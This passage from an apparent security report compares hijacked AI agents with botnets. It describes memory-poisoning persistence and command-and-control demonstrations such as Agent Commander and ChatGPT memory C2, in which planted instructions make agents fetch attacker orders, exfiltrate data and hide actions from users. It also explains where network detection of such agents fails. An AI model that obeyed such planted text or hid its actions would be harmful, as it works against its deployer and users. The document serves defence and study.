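Letting an agent keep reading a poisoned source is like leaving a stolen password unchanged after a breach. If a deployer clears the agent's memory but leaves a malicious document in the shared folder that the agent reads every morning, the agent may soon save the same instruction again. Suppose each reading independently has a one-in-five chance of causing this. After ten readings, the chance that the agent has been compromised again is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

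This is inferred rather than measured. MemHarmBench tests the opposite case, in which the source is gone and the memory remains. The closest evidence is the self-renewing attack in *Zombie Agents*, where repeated visits to one page kept the instruction in a memory that would otherwise have lost it.

The comparison with Mirai is also imperfect, because Mirai's bots searched for victims, whereas a poisoned document takes effect only when an agent reads it. The risk of reinfection therefore depends on how often the agent returns to the source. It is high for a mailbox, code repository or support queue that the agent checks all the time, and low for a web page that it visited once. If infected agents can send messages to other agents, the comparison is closer, because a cleaned agent may receive the instruction again from one of them.

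Some defenders have proposed resetting AI systems continually, so that nothing an attacker plants can last. Brodt and colleagues judge that this limits how long a compromise lasts but does not prevent the first injection. The deployer also loses much of the continuity that makes memory useful. Mirai suggests that frequent resets also do little good if reinfection is just as frequent.

### What each defensive action removes

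Matsuoka uses an invented company to show how a partial cleanup can fail. Deleting a malicious email does not remove what the agent has already saved from it. Replacing the model leaves a malicious add-on in place, and restoring a backup may bring the planted instruction back. The table applies the same reasoning to the usual defensive actions.

| Action | What it removes | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|
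| Ending the session | Instructions that exist only in the current prompt | Planted memories, poisoned documents, malicious add-ons, stolen credentials, programs on the host |
| Clearing memory | Planted memories and their copies, if the deployer clears everything | The source they came from, malicious add-ons, stolen credentials, programs on the host |
| Changing the model | A backdoor in the old model's weights | Every instruction stored outside the model, stolen credentials, programs on the host |
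| Rebuilding the host | The attacker's programs, and any agent files stored only on that machine | Memory on a vendor's servers, poisoned documents elsewhere, stolen credentials, anything that an infected backup restores |
| Revoking credentials | The attacker's use of the old keys and accounts | Planted instructions, poisoned documents, malicious add-ons, programs on the host |

Changing the model may still reduce the harm, because models differ in how readily they act on planted text. Yang and colleagues tried the same tailored text on several models with Letta's memory. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 46% of later tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna but in only 5% with GPT-5.4-mini. However, the text was still in memory. GPT-5.4-mini was also not safer in general, since with Memora it acted on the planted text more often than GPT-5.6-Luna did.

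Revoking credentials works against an attacker who has copied them, but a hijacked agent can misuse its credentials without handing them over. If the deployer issues new ones while the planted instruction is still in the agent's memory, the agent can use those for the attacker too.

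## How attackers send orders to hijacked agents

A planted instruction covers only what the attacker anticipated when writing it. To give a hijacked agent a new task, the attacker needs a command and control (C2) channel. Botnet operators faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and their solutions trade off speed against the risk of losing the botnet.

### Four designs from botnets

In the simplest design, every bot contacts one central server. *The Zombie Roundup* (Cooke, Jahanian and McPherson, 2005) reported that most known bots at the time used Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a text chat system in which people join named channels. The bots joined a channel, the controller posted a command there, and they all received it almost at once.

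A central server is also easy to attack. Defenders may notice many machines contacting the same address, and once they find the server, they can cut off the whole botnet. Network operators told Cooke and colleagues that botnets once had 80,000 to 140,000 machines but had since shrunk to a few hundred to a few thousand, partly because smaller botnets were harder to detect.

Controllers can make a central server harder to cut off by changing its domain name. Each bot calculates a list of names from the current date and tries them in turn until a server gives a valid answer. The controller runs the same calculation and registers one of the names in advance. If defenders block that name, the bots try the next one.

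In a peer-to-peer botnet, such as the long-lived Sality, the bots pass orders to one another and need no central server. Defenders who seize one bot do not gain control of the rest. But the software is harder to write, and the controller cannot be sure when or whether an order will arrive. Outsiders may also be able to join the network. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova et al., 2009) describes how researchers studied the Storm botnet by searching its peer-to-peer network for infected machines.

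A controller can also leave orders on a legitimate service, such as a message board, for the bots to read. The bots' traffic then goes to a site that many people visit anyway. Cooke and colleagues considered such drop points slow, and saw this as a reason for controllers to prefer IRC. Even so, some bots in their experiment downloaded posts from popular message boards to find their server.

| Design | Speed | Single point of failure | Visible traces |
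|---|---|---|---|
| One central server | Fast | The server or its domain name | Many machines contacting one address |
| Domain names computed by the bots | Fast once a bot finds the server | No single name, but anyone who registers an upcoming name first can receive the bots' traffic | Attempts to reach names that nobody has registered |
| Peer-to-peer | Slower, with no guarantee of delivery | None | Connections between infected machines, which outsiders may be able to map |
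| Orders on a legitimate service | Depends on how often the bots look | The account or page that holds the orders | Traffic to a service that many other people use |

Cooke and colleagues rated central control as fast but easy to destroy, and peer-to-peer control as intermediate in both speed and resilience. They also considered a design in which each bot knows of at most one other and passes messages by scanning the internet at random for other bots. This design would be very hard to destroy, but messages would be extremely slow and defenders could notice the scanning. They based these ratings on judgment rather than measurement.

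Dagon, Gu and colleagues (2007) proposed ways to measure the trade-off in *A Taxonomy of Botnet Structures*. Effectiveness depends on how many bots the controller can reach and how much bandwidth they have. Robustness depends on how well the bots stay connected when defenders remove some of them. Efficiency depends on how many hops a message needs. It is measured as the average of 1/d over all pairs of machines, where d is the number of hops between them and a pair with no connection counts as zero.

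An example with 100 machines shows the conflict. If 99 bots connect only to one server, the average is 0.51, but it drops to zero when defenders remove the server. If the machines instead form a ring, with each connected to two neighbours, the average is only 0.09, but removing one machine barely changes it.

Real peer-to-peer botnets have more connections than a ring, so their messages need fewer hops. In Dagon and colleagues' models, randomly connected botnets withstood random losses and targeted removals, but botnets that relied on a few well-connected hubs broke up when defenders removed the hubs.

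### The Torpig takeover

In 2009, Stone-Gross and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, used the Torpig botnet's control design against its owners. Torpig stole bank details and passwords from Windows computers and uploaded them to its controllers every 20 minutes. To find their server, the bots calculated a new domain name each week and tried it with the endings .com, .net and .biz. If none worked, they tried a name that changed daily, and then a few fixed names.

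To keep control, the criminals had to own at least one name on the list and stop anyone else from getting an earlier one. They usually registered only the week's .com name, sometimes with the .net name as a backup, and did not register many names in advance. The researchers worked out the calculation and bought the .com and .net names for three weeks, starting on 25 January 2009. They then set up a sinkhole, a server run by defenders that receives the bots' traffic in place of their controller.

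Torpig accepted any server that answered in the right format, so its bots treated the sinkhole as genuine. The researchers had to keep answering, or the bots would have moved on to the .biz names, which the criminals owned. The researchers' .com name was suspended after six days because of a complaint, but the bots could still reach them through the backup .net name.

In ten days, the sinkhole received almost 70 gigabytes of data, including the login details of 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions, according to *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2011). The researchers worked with internet providers and law enforcement to help notify victims. They sent the bots no new settings and no command to uninstall Torpig, because an unexpected change might have disrupted a critical computer, such as a hospital server.

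The takeover ended on 4 February, when the criminals sent the bots a new version of Torpig that calculated different names. They sent it through Mebroot, the program that had installed Torpig and had its own control channel. In November 2009, around 50,000 infected machines were online at once, about as many as during the takeover. The criminals had also made Torpig's communications harder to imitate, though the researchers could not tell whether this was a response to their work.

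Defenders can't always afford to register the names first. Newer variants of Conficker, another malicious program, computed 50,000 names a day, and its controllers needed only one that worked. At $5 to $10 per name, buying a year's worth would have cost about $91 million to $183 million.

Conficker's bots also checked that messages came from their controller, so researchers who received their traffic could not give them orders. A hijacked agent that reads its orders as ordinary text has no such check built in. Anyone who gains control of the page or server it reads, such as a defender or a rival criminal, could therefore redirect it. They could exploit the same weakness the first attacker used, which is the agent's difficulty in separating instructions from data.

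### Why counting addresses overstates a botnet's size

The takeover also let the researchers count the infected computers with unusual accuracy. Each bot sent an identifier derived from its hard disk, which they combined with details of the operating system and the Torpig version to tell nearly all the machines apart. After excluding machines that apparently belonged to other researchers, Stone-Gross and colleagues counted 182,800 infected computers. These had contacted the sinkhole from 1,247,642 IP addresses, almost seven times as many.

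Most of the difference arose because internet providers often give a customer's connection a new address. One infected computer had 694 addresses in ten days, and Stone-Gross and colleagues found 706 machines with more than 100 each. Address counts can also be too low, because several computers in a home or office may share one address.

The gap between the number of bots and the number of addresses also depends on how long the count runs. Within a single hour, the number of bots was only 1.3% lower, because bots checked in every 20 minutes and few changed address in between. Over a day, it was 36.5% lower. Torpig's size could correctly be given as just under 49,000, the average number of bots online at once, or as 182,800, the number of machines infected over the ten days.

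Counts based on IP addresses could be too high or too low for agents as well. An assistant on a laptop may change address whenever its owner travels, while thousands of agents on a vendor's servers may share a few addresses.

### What an agent needs to receive orders

Brodt and colleagues set two conditions for C2 through prompts: a lasting foothold and outside content that the attacker can write. The foothold, such as an instruction in memory, makes the agent look for orders, and the content it fetches supplies them.

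Many useful agents meet the requirement for outside content because they are built to read web pages and messages. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee control, because the model must also act on the orders. An attacker who wants to steal data also needs a way to get it out, though orders to delete a file or post a message don't require one.

### The ChatGPT demonstration of October 2024

In Johann Rehberger's demonstration, an instruction planted in ChatGPT's memory made it check public pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for new orders. Attackers have long used legitimate services in the same way to pass orders to malicious programs.

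Rehberger had intended each compromised ChatGPT to check for orders once a day, but for the demonstration he made it check whenever the user started a new conversation. According to his blog, Embrace The Red, one order changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory. Another told ChatGPT to draw a picture based on its memories of the user, whom the planted memories described as a 102-year-old called Neo.

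ChatGPT could read orders on GitHub, but Rehberger could not see data that ChatGPT sent to the site, so he had to find another permitted service to receive stolen data. A defender could therefore have stopped either the orders or the theft without stopping the other.

Brodt and colleagues call this the first command-and-control (C2) capability native to promptware. Rehberger described it as the foundation for a new kind of botnet, but he did not report controlling many ChatGPT users' assistants.

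### Agents that run all day

The ChatGPT demonstration depended on the user starting a conversation. OpenClaw's half-hourly heartbeat, by contrast, gives a controller a regular opportunity to send orders.

In February 2026, the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack in which one malicious web page made an OpenClaw agent take new commands from a remote server. According to MITRE (2026), an American research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, the page got the agent to run a script that planted instructions in the agent's future prompts. After the script had run, the agent itself acted as the bot, following the attacker's instructions.

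Zenity's *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes a different channel: a chat connection that the attacker controls and gets the agent to add, without the user clicking on anything. The agent can then keep receiving the attacker's messages, much as it receives its deployer's.

Some attackers may not need to build a channel. In January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet. The researcher was able to obtain credentials for connected applications and give orders through the agent's own chat window. Closing the interface would end an attacker's control unless they had also set up another way to control the agent.

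### Agent Commander

Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, from March 2026, describes the public demonstration that most resembles a botnet. Rehberger built a central server that hijacked agents regularly check for tasks. Its dashboard lists the agents, and the controller can send them orders and receive text or images in return.

The demonstration covered OpenClaw and two similar assistants, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw. Each attack began with something an agent might normally handle. One received a malicious email, another analysed a document and the third visited a website. The email attack needed no action from the user. Rehberger then used the agents' regular or scheduled activity to make them keep contacting his server.

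The controller gave the orders in ordinary language. One told an agent to open an Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it. Others could have an agent examine the computer and write a summary, or watch a website for changes. He described the result he wanted, and the agent worked out how to achieve it with its tools. This required no conventional malware on the deployer's machine.

Some agents followed the planted instructions only in part, and one eventually began to ignore them entirely. In another case, an OpenClaw agent identified the planted instruction while summarising the day's notes for its memory, but the instruction had been in place for some time by then.

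The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at catching the attacks, although Rehberger eventually found reliable ways around it. NanoClaw defaulted to a very old model, which made it easy to hijack. Rehberger advises against using a cheaper model for an agent's routine checks. Deployers can save money by running the checks less often instead.

Embrace The Red does not give success rates, so it is unclear how often these failures occurred. The demonstration shows that one server can control several kinds of agent, but not how many agents it could control for weeks or months. Rehberger has not released the tool publicly.

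### AML.T0108 and SesameOp

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a technique called *AI Agent* (AML.T0108), in which an attacker abuses agents on a victim's system for command and control. The attacker may use prompt injection to change an agent's behaviour and then rely on the agent's tools to fetch commands and carry them out. The attacker may also tell the agent not to report its actions to the user.

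This definition is broader than that of a hijacked agent under remote control, because it makes lasting control optional. A technique's inclusion in the catalogue also does not mean that criminals commonly use it. In its investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE graded the poisoning of an agent's memory or conversation as "demonstrated" rather than "realized", its label for techniques used in real attacks. MITRE has not yet linked AML.T0108 to any countermeasures in D3FEND, its companion catalogue of defences.

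SesameOp is a malicious program used in a real attack, not a hijacked agent. Microsoft's investigators found it in July 2025 while responding to a break-in that had already lasted several months. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) concludes that the attackers wanted long-term access for espionage. The program communicated through OpenAI's Assistants API, which developers use to build assistants on OpenAI's models.

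The attackers used this interface to leave encrypted orders in an OpenAI account. SesameOp collected the orders, ran them on the infected machine and posted the encrypted results back. The attackers could also leave an instruction to wait. No language model interpreted the orders, so SesameOp was an ordinary bot that used an AI company's service to exchange messages.

The channel depended on an OpenAI account. After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI disabled the account and key that it believed the attackers had used. OpenAI also planned to retire the interface in August 2026. Closing an account stops orders that pass through it but does not remove the malicious program from a victim's computer.

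A hijacked agent might instead use the provider's model to interpret orders from elsewhere, such as a web page, so the attacker would not need an account with the provider. The requests would come from the deployer's account, and closing it would also stop the agent's legitimate work. SesameOp shows that criminals have used an AI service to relay orders, but not that they have controlled agents through prompts.

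### What controllers gain and lose by using plain language

Plain-language orders reduce the skill a controller needs. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyses more than 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking attacker who ran a botnet with his own AI agent, Google's Gemini CLI. He described what he wanted in plain Russian, and the agent designed, wrote, installed and debugged the software. Moving the live botnet to a new control server took six minutes, with the attacker doing only 11% of the work.

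That case is good evidence that AI can do much of a controller's technical work, but weaker evidence about hijacked agents. The attacker could choose his own tool and correct it as it worked, whereas the controller of a hijacked agent has to use whatever model, tools and permissions the deployer has chosen.

The same plain-language order can also work on different machines. An ordinary bot has a fixed set of commands, and its program must already contain the method for each one. An agent can check which tools and accounts are available and choose a method itself, but this flexibility also makes it follow orders less reliably.

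Rehberger expects attackers to lose exact control over what happens. He suggests that an attack might work correctly about 50% of the time, though he says he picked the number at random. At that rate, 1,000 agents given the same order would produce about 500 correct results. That could be enough for advertising fraud, where the attacker does not care which agents succeed. An attacker who wants one particular company's files would have only an even chance of getting them.

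Tasks with several stages would be even less reliable. If a task required five orders to succeed in sequence, and each had an independent 50% chance, the task would succeed about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). This is only an illustration, because an agent may notice a mistake and try again. Mirai's controllers did not have this problem because their bots were identical.

Agents could also become less predictable when several attackers compete to control them. When Cooke and colleagues connected unprotected Windows computers to the internet, a machine often joined several botnets at once. Separate malicious programs can run side by side on one computer, but two attackers' instructions in an agent's memory might enter the same prompt and conflict, making it hard to predict which the model will follow.

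Most of the public demonstrations also rely on a central point, a weakness that older botnets tried to avoid. Agent Commander and the HiddenLayer attack each used a remote server, and the ChatGPT demonstration used pages on one website. None used computed domain names or peer-to-peer control. If defenders had closed the central point, the agents would have stopped receiving new orders, although the planted instructions could have remained.

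Criminals might choose a different design. Researchers often use the simplest design that demonstrates an attack, and they do not need it to survive a police operation. Controllers of ordinary botnets adopted more complicated designs when defenders disrupted the simple ones. Attackers and defenders have not yet publicly fought over hijacked agents in this way, so the demonstrations provide little evidence about which design would last.

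### Would agents need fewer check-ins?

Rehberger predicts that hijacked agents will not need to check in often. He compares them to spies who work independently and occasionally leave information at an agreed place. His own demonstration did not work that way. An OpenClaw agent that checked in at every default heartbeat would contact Agent Commander 48 times a day, not far below Torpig's 72.

The prediction is plausible because a controller can give an agent a broad goal, such as watching a website and reporting changes, and let it choose the steps. An ordinary bot can also work alone for long periods, but only on tasks its programmer has prepared. Torpig, for example, didn't need a new order each time it stole a password. An agent could work alone on a wider range of tasks.

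How often a bot checks in also depends on what it does. Torpig contacted its server every 20 minutes to upload stolen data, while Mebroot, which mainly installed and updated other programs, contacted its server every two hours. An agent collecting information for a monthly report could wait much longer. But a denial-of-service attack needs many bots to act at the same time, and a residential proxy has to stay available to customers.

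Hijacked agents don't always obey reliably, which is a reason to expect more check-ins. A controller who hears nothing for a month cannot tell whether the agent is still working, has misunderstood the task or has lost the planted instruction. Agent Commander's failures included partial obedience and an agent that stopped obeying, both of which would be harder to notice with less contact. More capable models might carry out long tasks more reliably, but might also be more likely to recognise a malicious instruction.

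The prediction is therefore most plausible for slow work such as espionage, and less plausible for the services that many large botnets sell. No public demonstration has tested it by leaving hijacked agents alone for weeks and measuring how much of their work they completed.

If the prediction is right, these botnets will be harder to count. Torpig's hourly figures were accurate because every online bot checked in several times an hour. If agents checked in once a day at random times, an hourly count would include only about one in 24 of them. Counting for several weeks would include more, but many agents would be counted more than once as their addresses changed.

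## What network telemetry can and cannot show

Network telemetry records which machines communicated, when, and how much data they sent, so a check-in leaves traces even if nobody can read the message. Between 2007 and 2012, researchers developed several ways to detect bots from network traffic, often without a copy of the malicious program. Each method relies on assumptions about how bots behave, and some of these assumptions fail for agents.

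### Matching the events of an infection

In *BotHunter* (2007), Gu, Porras and colleagues described a system that watches the boundary between an organisation's network and the internet. For each machine inside, it looks for five kinds of event:

1. An outside machine scans it for weaknesses.
2. An outside machine sends it an exploit.
3. It downloads a program.
4. It contacts a controller.
5. It scans outside machines for new victims.

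A single scan or download proves little, because both happen all the time. BotHunter reports an infection only if it detects at least two of four events: an exploit, a download, contact with a controller, and outgoing scanning. The events can come in any order but must fall within a set period, which was four minutes in one experiment.

Over three weeks in spring 2007, BotHunter detected 1,920 of 2,019 malware infections (95.1%) on the researchers' decoy Windows machines. Corrupted data caused most of the misses. On a Georgia Tech campus network, BotHunter's sensors raised more than 20,000 warnings a day for four months, but it produced only 98 reports from them. The researchers could not fully check all 98, so they counted them all as false alarms, which puts the false alarm rate at about one a day at most.

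BotHunter's method works when an infection causes conspicuous network activity. BotHunter also compares the contents of messages with known patterns, and Gu and colleagues noted that bots could evade it by encrypting their control traffic.

### Finding machines that act together

Gu, Zhang and Lee's *BotSniffer* (2008) detects bots without a list of known patterns. It assumes that bots run the same program and therefore respond to an order in similar ways at about the same time. If a controller tells its bots to start scanning, many machines connected to one server will begin within minutes of each other. People who use the same chat server rarely behave like that.

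BotSniffer groups machines by the server they contact and then watches each group over several rounds. In its simplest form, it asks in each round whether a large share of the group, such as half, responded together. Let θ₁ be the chance of a joint response if the group is a botnet, and θ₀ the chance if it is not. The group's score changes as follows:

- joint response: add ln(θ₁/θ₀)
- no joint response: add ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)), which is negative

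BotSniffer reports a botnet when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α), where α and β are the rates of false alarms and missed botnets the defender will accept. The researchers chose 0.5% for α and 1% for β, which puts the threshold at about 5.3. If θ₁ were 0.9 and θ₀ were 0.1, each joint response would add about 2.2 to the score, so three in a row would reach the threshold.

BotSniffer found the botnet in all eight test recordings, some of which the researchers had made in small test networks. It also wrongly flagged 11 of 6,848 ordinary chat servers. All 11 errors came from an extra test for networks with only one visible bot, not from comparing machines.

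In one of the recordings, the bots waited a random time between check-ins, which defeated a test that looked for regular timing on a single machine. Comparing machines as a group still worked because several bots carried out their orders within the same period.

The machines in a peer-to-peer botnet have no common server, so they can't be grouped by the server they contact. *BotMiner* (2008), by Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, instead groups machines once by their pattern of communication (connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second) and once by suspicious activities, such as scanning, sending spam or downloading the same program. Machines that are grouped together both times are probably bots.

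To test BotMiner, researchers recorded ten days of traffic at Georgia Tech and added recordings of eight botnets to one of the days. BotMiner detected all eight, including two that were peer-to-peer, and found every bot in six of them. On the ten days of normal traffic, it wrongly flagged between 0% and 1% of machines a day. The detection results are slightly overstated because some of the botnet recordings did not contain the malicious activity itself, and the researchers assumed that their sensors would have noticed it.

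BotMiner defines a botnet as a coordinated group of bots. If a controller sends each bot a different order through a different channel, the paper treats the machines as separate infections, which its method does not try to find. It considers this way of running a botnet unlikely because it makes more work for the controller.

### Spotting failed lookups

Before a machine can contact a server by name, it has to look up the name's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). Bots that compute their controller's domain names try many that nobody has registered, and these lookups fail. Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues used failed lookups, which most detection systems had ignored, to find botnets (*From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots*, 2012).

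Pleiades groups the domain names in failed lookups by features such as length, apparent randomness and letter frequencies. Separately, it groups names that the same machines tried to look up. If an overlapping set of machines tried to look up similar names, those machines are probably running the same malicious program.

Pleiades ran for 15 months at a large North American internet provider that served more than two million machines a day. It found 12 name-generating algorithms, six of which matched no known malware. Each algorithm was running on an average of 32 machines, or about one in 60,000, on the day it was discovered. A defender who can see traffic from enough machines can therefore detect even a very small botnet if its bots behave in the same unusual way.

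Harmless software can also look up random-looking domain names. Google's Chrome browser looked up three each time it started, to test whether the internet provider was redirecting failed lookups. The detection system Pleiades reported this as a variant of a known botnet until the researchers trained it to recognise the pattern.

### Do the assumptions hold for agents?

BotHunter relies on an infection causing several suspicious events on the network, and few agent hijackings do. A prompt injection can arrive in an email or web page that the agent would have read anyway, so there may be no scan, exploit or downloaded program. Contact with the controller would then be the only sign, and BotHunter requires more than one. The method would still be useful if an attacker used the agent to install an ordinary bot or to scan other machines.

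The assumption that bots act alike is only partly true of hijacked agents. Two agents given the same order may carry it out with different tools, and one may ignore it. BotSniffer can handle some variation in timing, but it needs a recognisable activity to compare. BotSniffer and BotMiner look for activity such as scanning and spam, whereas a hijacked agent might copy documents through a service its deployer uses every day.

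Agents that haven't been hijacked also resemble one another. A company's assistants may all run the same software on the same half-hourly schedule and use the same model provider. Close similarity between machines was a reason for suspicion in the networks that Gu and colleagues studied, but in an agent fleet it may only mean that one department set up all the agents.

A third assumption is that bots contact servers that ordinary users don't. BotMiner filtered out traffic to the 100 most popular websites in the United States and in the world, and its developers acknowledged that it would miss a controller who used one of them. They noted that defenders could turn the filter off, but this helps less with agents, because many agents that haven't been hijacked also read popular sites all day. In the 2024 ChatGPT demonstration, for example, the commands were on GitHub.

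Pleiades assumes that bots search for their controller among computed domain names, so it would have found nothing in the public demonstrations with hijacked agents. An agent that guesses web addresses might also cause failed lookups without being hijacked.

Encrypted control traffic can sometimes still be recognised, because encryption hides a message's contents but not its timing or approximate size. *CoCoSpot* recognised encrypted control channels partly from the sequence of message lengths. In tests on more than 20 botnets, it identified over 88% of control connections and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of others. But bots send the same few kinds of message repeatedly, whereas plain-language orders to an agent and its replies probably vary too much in length for this method to work as well.

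Some signals should carry over to agents:

- **Scheduled check-ins.** An agent that contacts an unfamiliar server every half hour, day and night, is worth investigating. The schedule alone is weak evidence, because honest agents have schedules too.
- **Shared destinations.** Agent Commander's hijacked agents all reported to one server. If such agents belonged to a single deployer, that server would appear in the records of each of them and perhaps of no other machine.
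- **Unusual volumes.** Uploading screenshots or a mailbox sends far more data than reading a web page does.

Shared destinations are probably the strongest of these signals. If each of 20,000 uncompromised agents independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of visiting an obscure server on a given day, an average of two would visit, and the chance of 20 or more visiting would be less than one in a trillion. But real agents do not act independently. An update to a popular add-on could send hundreds of them to the same new server within hours, so a defender would still have to find out why they went there.

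### What studies of agent traffic have found

Recent studies show that encrypted traffic can reveal a lot about agents. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded the traffic between users and 50 agents. They split each recording into short time slices and counted the packets and bytes in each. A web search, for instance, caused one burst of traffic when the agent retrieved pages and another when it wrote its summary.

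A classifier trained on these patterns recognised five types of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy. It also identified which of the 50 agents had produced the traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866. (An F1 score combines the share of identifications that were right with the share of actual cases found, and 1 is perfect.) Most scores stayed above 0.8 when the traffic included agents that were not in the training data. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers wrote prompts to bring out each agent's main function.

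One part of *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examined direct interactions with ten language models. It used 176 statistics computed from the encrypted traffic, such as burst and pause lengths, and no message content. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that the benchmark identified which model was in use with 97.7% balanced accuracy, which gives each model equal weight. The benchmark also found that a single agent's traffic can be enough to reveal the kind of task.

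Identifying an agent, a model or a task does not show whether an attacker has hijacked the agent. A classifier that recognises a coding assistant from its traffic would presumably still label it a coding assistant after an attacker had taken it over. Recognising types of behaviour could be more useful, since an expense assistant that starts running code would be suspicious. But the type of behaviour would not change if the attacker used the assistant for something it normally does, such as sending an email.

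Canale and Soulis studied a related problem, how a company can find agents that employees run without approval. They argue that behaviour alone cannot show whether a program is an agent, because every agent can have a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. If the two have the same observable behaviour, such as the programs they start and the timing of their connections, a detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way. It will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the twin.

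The researchers tested this on one Windows laptop with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs, three of which were twins. Two simple behavioural rules wrongly flagged all three twins. The researchers' program, Agent Detector, also checks whether the remote service belongs to a known AI company. It flagged none of the twins and detected all 12 agents in most of its five runs. However, the researchers had corrected some of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same tests, so its performance on new cases is less certain.

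Canale and Soulis tested only simple rules about which programs were running and whether they had connections. They acknowledge that real agents and ordinary scripts are not identical, and that a detector using finer timing details might be able to separate them.

Hijacking makes the problem harder. Agent Detector can separate an agent from its twin because they contact different services. But a hijacked agent is still the same program, with the same account and model provider. If it gets its orders from a site it already visits, its behaviour and the services it contacts may look normal, and only the text it reads will have changed.

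### Why a good detector can still give mostly false alarms

Even a detector that can tell hijacked agents from honest ones most of the time may be of limited use if hijackings are rare. Suppose a deployer runs 20,000 agents and attackers have hijacked 20 of them. A detector catches 95% of the hijacked agents and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- true alerts: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- false alerts: 19,980 × 0.01 ≈ 200

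Suppose a network has 20 hijacked agents and about 20,000 honest ones, and a detector catches 19 of the hijacked agents but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Only 19 of its roughly 219 alerts are real (about 9%). If it wrongly flags 0.01% of honest agents instead, it raises about two false alerts, and 19 of about 21 alerts are real (90%). Catching the last hijacked agent would add only one true alert, while lowering the false-alarm rate spares investigators about 198 needless inquiries.

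The 1% figure is realistic for a research system. On its worst day, BotMiner wrongly flagged nine of 871 machines. If each alert took half an hour to check, 200 false alerts would take an investigator 100 hours, and more could arrive the next day.

Published error rates are also hard to compare because researchers count different things. BotSniffer reports false alarms as a share of servers, BotMiner as a share of machines and CoCoSpot as a share of connections. Even if only 0.1% of connections were wrongly flagged, an agent that makes 1,000 connections a day would cause one false alarm a day on average, and a fleet of 20,000 such agents would cause 20,000.

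Combining two tests can greatly reduce false alerts. Suppose a second test has the same 95% and 1% rates, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If the deployer investigates only agents that both tests flag, the tests still catch about 18 hijacked agents, and false alerts fall from 200 to about two. BotHunter and BotMiner reduce false alerts in the same way, by requiring several kinds of evidence. In practice, however, the errors are often related. An agent that has not been hijacked may start a new job, contact new servers and send more data on the same day, so both tests flag it.

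### Where defenders can look

How well any of these tests can work depends on where the defender collects the data. The table compares five vantage points.

| Vantage point | What it can show | What it misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's network | Destinations, times and volumes for all agents on the network | Message contents, most actions inside an online service, agents on other networks | Moderate: reveals which services people use and when |
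| Host (the computer that runs the agent) | Which program made a connection and which other programs it started | Agents on a vendor's servers, and often those in virtual machines | Moderate to high: involves monitoring someone's computer |
| Agent logs | Prompts, tool calls, results and changes to memory, if the software records them | Anything the software doesn't record, other deployers' agents | Very high: may contain emails, documents and private conversations |
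| Model provider | Prompts and replies from many deployers | Models that run locally, actions whose results never return to the model | Very high: one company examines many customers' content |
| Sites visited | Requests to one site from many deployers' agents | What the agents do elsewhere | Low for a small site, high for a mail service or large platform |

Network telemetry gives the deployer a broad view but little detail. Canale and Soulis point out that network records show a connection to an AI company's service but not which program opened it, so an approved assistant and an employee's home-made script can look the same. Laptops also spend much of their time outside the company's network, and a newer encryption standard can hide the name of the site a machine is contacting.

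Monitoring the host fills some of these gaps. Sysmon, a Microsoft tool for recording activity on Windows, can log new programs, network connections and domain lookups, along with the program responsible for each. Agent Detector instead briefly scans the machine every hour. In tests, a single scan detected an intermittently active agent about one time in three. If the agent kept to that pattern and the scans were independent, five scans would have about an 87% chance of detecting it at least once.

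Host monitoring can work without reading people's conversations. Agent Detector never reads prompts or file contents, and it removes passwords and keys from what it records. It also shows employees a notice when it finds an unapproved agent. These limits make the monitoring less intrusive, but they also mean it cannot detect whether an approved agent is following someone else's instructions.

Network records can also reveal personal information. Zhang and colleagues guessed which of 12 broad occupational groups a person belonged to from the mix of agents that person used. For simulated users in occupations that rely heavily on language models, the correct group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. For 49 real participants, the figure was 69.1%. A deployer who analyses traffic in enough detail to detect hijacking may therefore learn things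 about employees that are unrelated to security.

Only a few organisations can see a group of hijacked agents that belong to different people. If an attacker hijacks one agent in each of 1,000 households, an owner who checks will see only one odd connection. A model provider might notice the same planted instruction in prompts from all 1,000 accounts. A website's operator could notice 1,000 unrelated agents repeatedly visiting one obscure page. An internet provider could find some of the agents using Pleiades's approach, but only if their traffic had something visible in common.

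Agents that run on a vendor's servers are harder for their deployers to monitor. Their traffic never crosses the deployer's network, and they leave little trace on the deployer's computer, so the deployer depends on whatever records the vendor provides.

### Are prompt and action logs indispensable?

Network records show where an agent went but not why, which is the reason to keep prompt and action logs as well. If an agent opens a page on GitHub and then sends an email, and the destinations, times and volumes are all normal, the network records can't show whether its deployer or an attacker asked for it. The prompt log can show which text came before the action, and the action log can show who received the email.

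Not every product keeps complete logs, and an agent's own account of its work is unreliable because an attacker can tell the agent to leave things out. A record written by the software around the model is more reliable. Someone must also recognise the malicious text among the harmless text, and the automatic filters that Xie and colleagues tried missed most of it.

The case for network records rests on botnet research. BotSniffer and BotMiner found groups of bots without knowing what programs they ran, and Pleiades discovered six unknown domain-generation algorithms from failed DNS lookups alone. A defender can find a group by noticing that certain machines share a traffic pattern that others lack, without understanding each order they receive. These records also take up little storage. BotMiner's took between 200 megabytes and one gigabyte a day for a campus network, so the researchers could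 store months of them.

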